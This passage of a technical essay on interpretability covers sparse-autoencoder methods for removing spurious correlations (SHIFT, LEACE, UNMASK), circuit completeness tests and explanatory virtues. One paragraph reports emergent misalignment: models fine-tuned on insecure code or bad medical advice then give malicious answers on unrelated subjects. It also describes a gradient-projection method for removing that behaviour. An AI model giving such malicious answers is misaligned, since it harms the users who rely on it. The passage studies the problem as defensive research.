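Researchers now use SHIFT mainly to grade autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) turned it into a standard test called Spurious Correlation Removal, which uses biographies and Amazon reviews and ablates the features that contribute most to a probe for the spurious label. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the task to test combinations of autoencoders, and *Aligned Training* (2026) used it to compare training methods. *Aligned Training* interprets a high score as a sign that an autoencoder has put the spurious attribute into its own features, which can be removed without harming the target concept. A good score is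 therefore evidence that two known concepts can be separated, but not that anyone could have discovered the spurious one, because the benchmark specifies it in advance.

### When one feature carries both kinds of information

Some internal features mix causal and spurious information. Suppose a feature's activity rises by 0.6 if the person is a nurse and by 0.4 if the person is a woman. Setting the feature to zero removes both the gender information and the more useful profession information, while leaving it alone keeps both.

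One response is to test the effect of removing each feature. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) sorts features into those linked only to a model's uncertainty, only to wrong answers, or to both (confounded features). It suppresses candidates one at a time and keeps a suppression only if the model becomes less uncertain without becoming less accurate. Choosing features by the fall in uncertainty alone had catastrophic results. The accuracy check needs test data on which relying on a spurious feature doesn't improve accuracy. On the biased biographies, ablating a gender feature would lower accuracy, so the same rule would leave that feature in place.

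Another method, LEACE, erases a direction in the activations instead of a whole feature. Developed by Nora Belrose and colleagues, it removes the information that a linear classifier could use to predict a chosen concept. If the concept is gender and the data are the biased biographies, LEACE would also remove profession, because the gender and profession labels coincide. SHIFT avoids this problem because its autoencoders learn from general text, where men and women have many professions.

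Even with better-chosen data, erasure can reduce a model's accuracy. In *UNMASK*'s experiments on sentence pairs, LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on familiar data by about 15 percentage points, while RoBERTa lost only about 2 points on a related dataset. On toxic comments, the same method raised BERT's accuracy for the worst group from 59.0% to 65.4%, so the effect depends on how the model represents both the concept and the task.

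Some features can be hard to classify as causal or spurious, such as mentions of an identity in toxic comments. Naming a religion doesn't make a comment toxic, but it can help show whom an insult is aimed at. *UNMASK* compared models trained to discount its own features, six of which contained identity terms, with models trained to discount a list of insults. For each of the eight groups in the test, the models trained to discount *UNMASK*'s features were more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones.

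Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that the correlation should go and the internal feature should stay, because the model may need it for legitimate purposes. They study cases such as a model trained to write insecure code that then gives malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Their method fine-tunes the model once, takes the strongest direction uvᵀ in each part of the resulting weight change, and discards that fine-tuned version. It then repeats the training from the original model, subtracting from each gradient g its component along that direction:

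g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The model keeps its original use of the direction, but further training can't strengthen it. For a model trained on insecure code, this removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of task performance. For one trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold.

The method doesn't require anyone to label the spurious feature, but the proof that it finds the feature assumes that the spurious part of the training signal is coherent and much stronger than the task's part. If that assumption fails, the strongest direction could belong to the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting the direction before deciding whether to remove it, so a person still has to judge whether the feature is spurious.

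### When other parts of the network take over

Ablating features one at a time can miss a shortcut that has a backup. Suppose a classifier answers "nurse" if either a pronoun detector or a name detector indicates a woman. When both detectors are active, ablating either one alone doesn't change the answer, but ablating both does.

A test called completeness is meant to catch this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe it for circuits, which are sets of components C that supposedly explain a behaviour of the whole model M. If F measures performance, then for every subset K of the circuit,

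|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. A circuit containing only the pronoun detector fails, because removing that detector leaves the circuit unable to answer while the whole model still can. Checking every subset is impractical for large circuits, since 67 features have about 10²⁰ subsets.

Marks and colleagues ran a simpler check on subject-verb agreement. Ablating only a few features from their circuits, with the rest of the model intact, eliminated Pythia's ability to do the task, so no backup took over. For the profession classifier, retraining provides an indirect check. The new classifier could have used any trace of gender left in the activations, including in the autoencoders' errors, because it would still have predicted the biased labels. But agreement with gender fell from 54.0% to 52.0% on Pythia and stayed between 51% and 53% on both Gemma models. This is good evidence against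 compensation in these classifiers, where only the final layer was retrained. Retraining the whole network would give it more ways to rebuild the shortcut.

### Choosing between explanations of a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science for a list of explanatory virtues, properties that they believe make an explanation more likely to be true. They use these to choose between explanations of the same network that both look sound but conflict. In one case they cite, two research groups proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model on the same algorithmic task. An explanation must first be testable and trace a causal chain through real parts of the network. The other virtues include accuracy, simplicity, scope and success on new data.

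Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework measures simplicity by the number of entities, the description length, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. These measures can disagree. Describing an activation with two features from a dictionary of a million uses fewer entities than describing it with three features from a dictionary of a thousand, but the description is longer because identifying the features takes about 40 bits instead of about 30. They report that choosing autoencoders by description length instead of by the number of active features avoided unwanted splitting of features into narrower ones.

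Scope, which they call unification, is an explanation's ability to connect separate observations. For observations x₁ and x₂ and an explanation E, the connection is

log [ P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) P(x₂ | E)) ]

Suppose an ablation might stop a classifier from reacting to pronouns, first names, or both. Under an explanation E in which one shared gender feature drives both reactions, the ablation should stop both or neither. If each of these outcomes has probability ½, the joint probability of both reactions stopping is ½, while the product of their separate probabilities is ¼, so E connects them by one bit. An explanation with two independent mechanisms scores zero. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find circuit research weak by this standard because it usually explains one task at a time.

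But an explanation with wide scope may be wrong, and in two cases studied by Marks and colleagues, only internal measurements showed whether it was. Pythia used over 85% of the same features to match verbs to subjects across two kinds of intervening phrase, so a single explanation was largely right. In a group of texts where the model predicted the word "to", it appeared to use a single mechanism, but the circuit contained two.

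Simplicity faces a similar objection, since training may produce a messy network, and a simple explanation of it would then be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a complex explanation has little point because the network itself is already a complete causal model. This answers the objection only partly, as it shows that simple explanations are useful but not that they are more often true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a better reply in compact proofs, which convert an explanation into a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation gives a high guarantee with little computation, so a simple but false one gains nothing from its simplicity. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

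The framework also inherits the problem of choosing a language. It calls an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k is a measure of complexity. If k is description length in bits, this is the two-part total from the minimum description length principle with its sign reversed, and a different language can change which explanation comes out best. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is still an open question. They also count it as a virtue when an explanation's predictions rule out more possibilities, which conflicts with Bennett's preference for explanations that are no more specific than necessary.

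None of these virtues helps determine whether a feature is spurious. "This classifier relies on gendered words" is a simple explanation of the original biography classifier, covers most of the 67 features, and correctly predicts mistakes about male nurses. The explanation would have the same virtues if the classifier had been built to recognise gender, in which case gender would be the intended feature.
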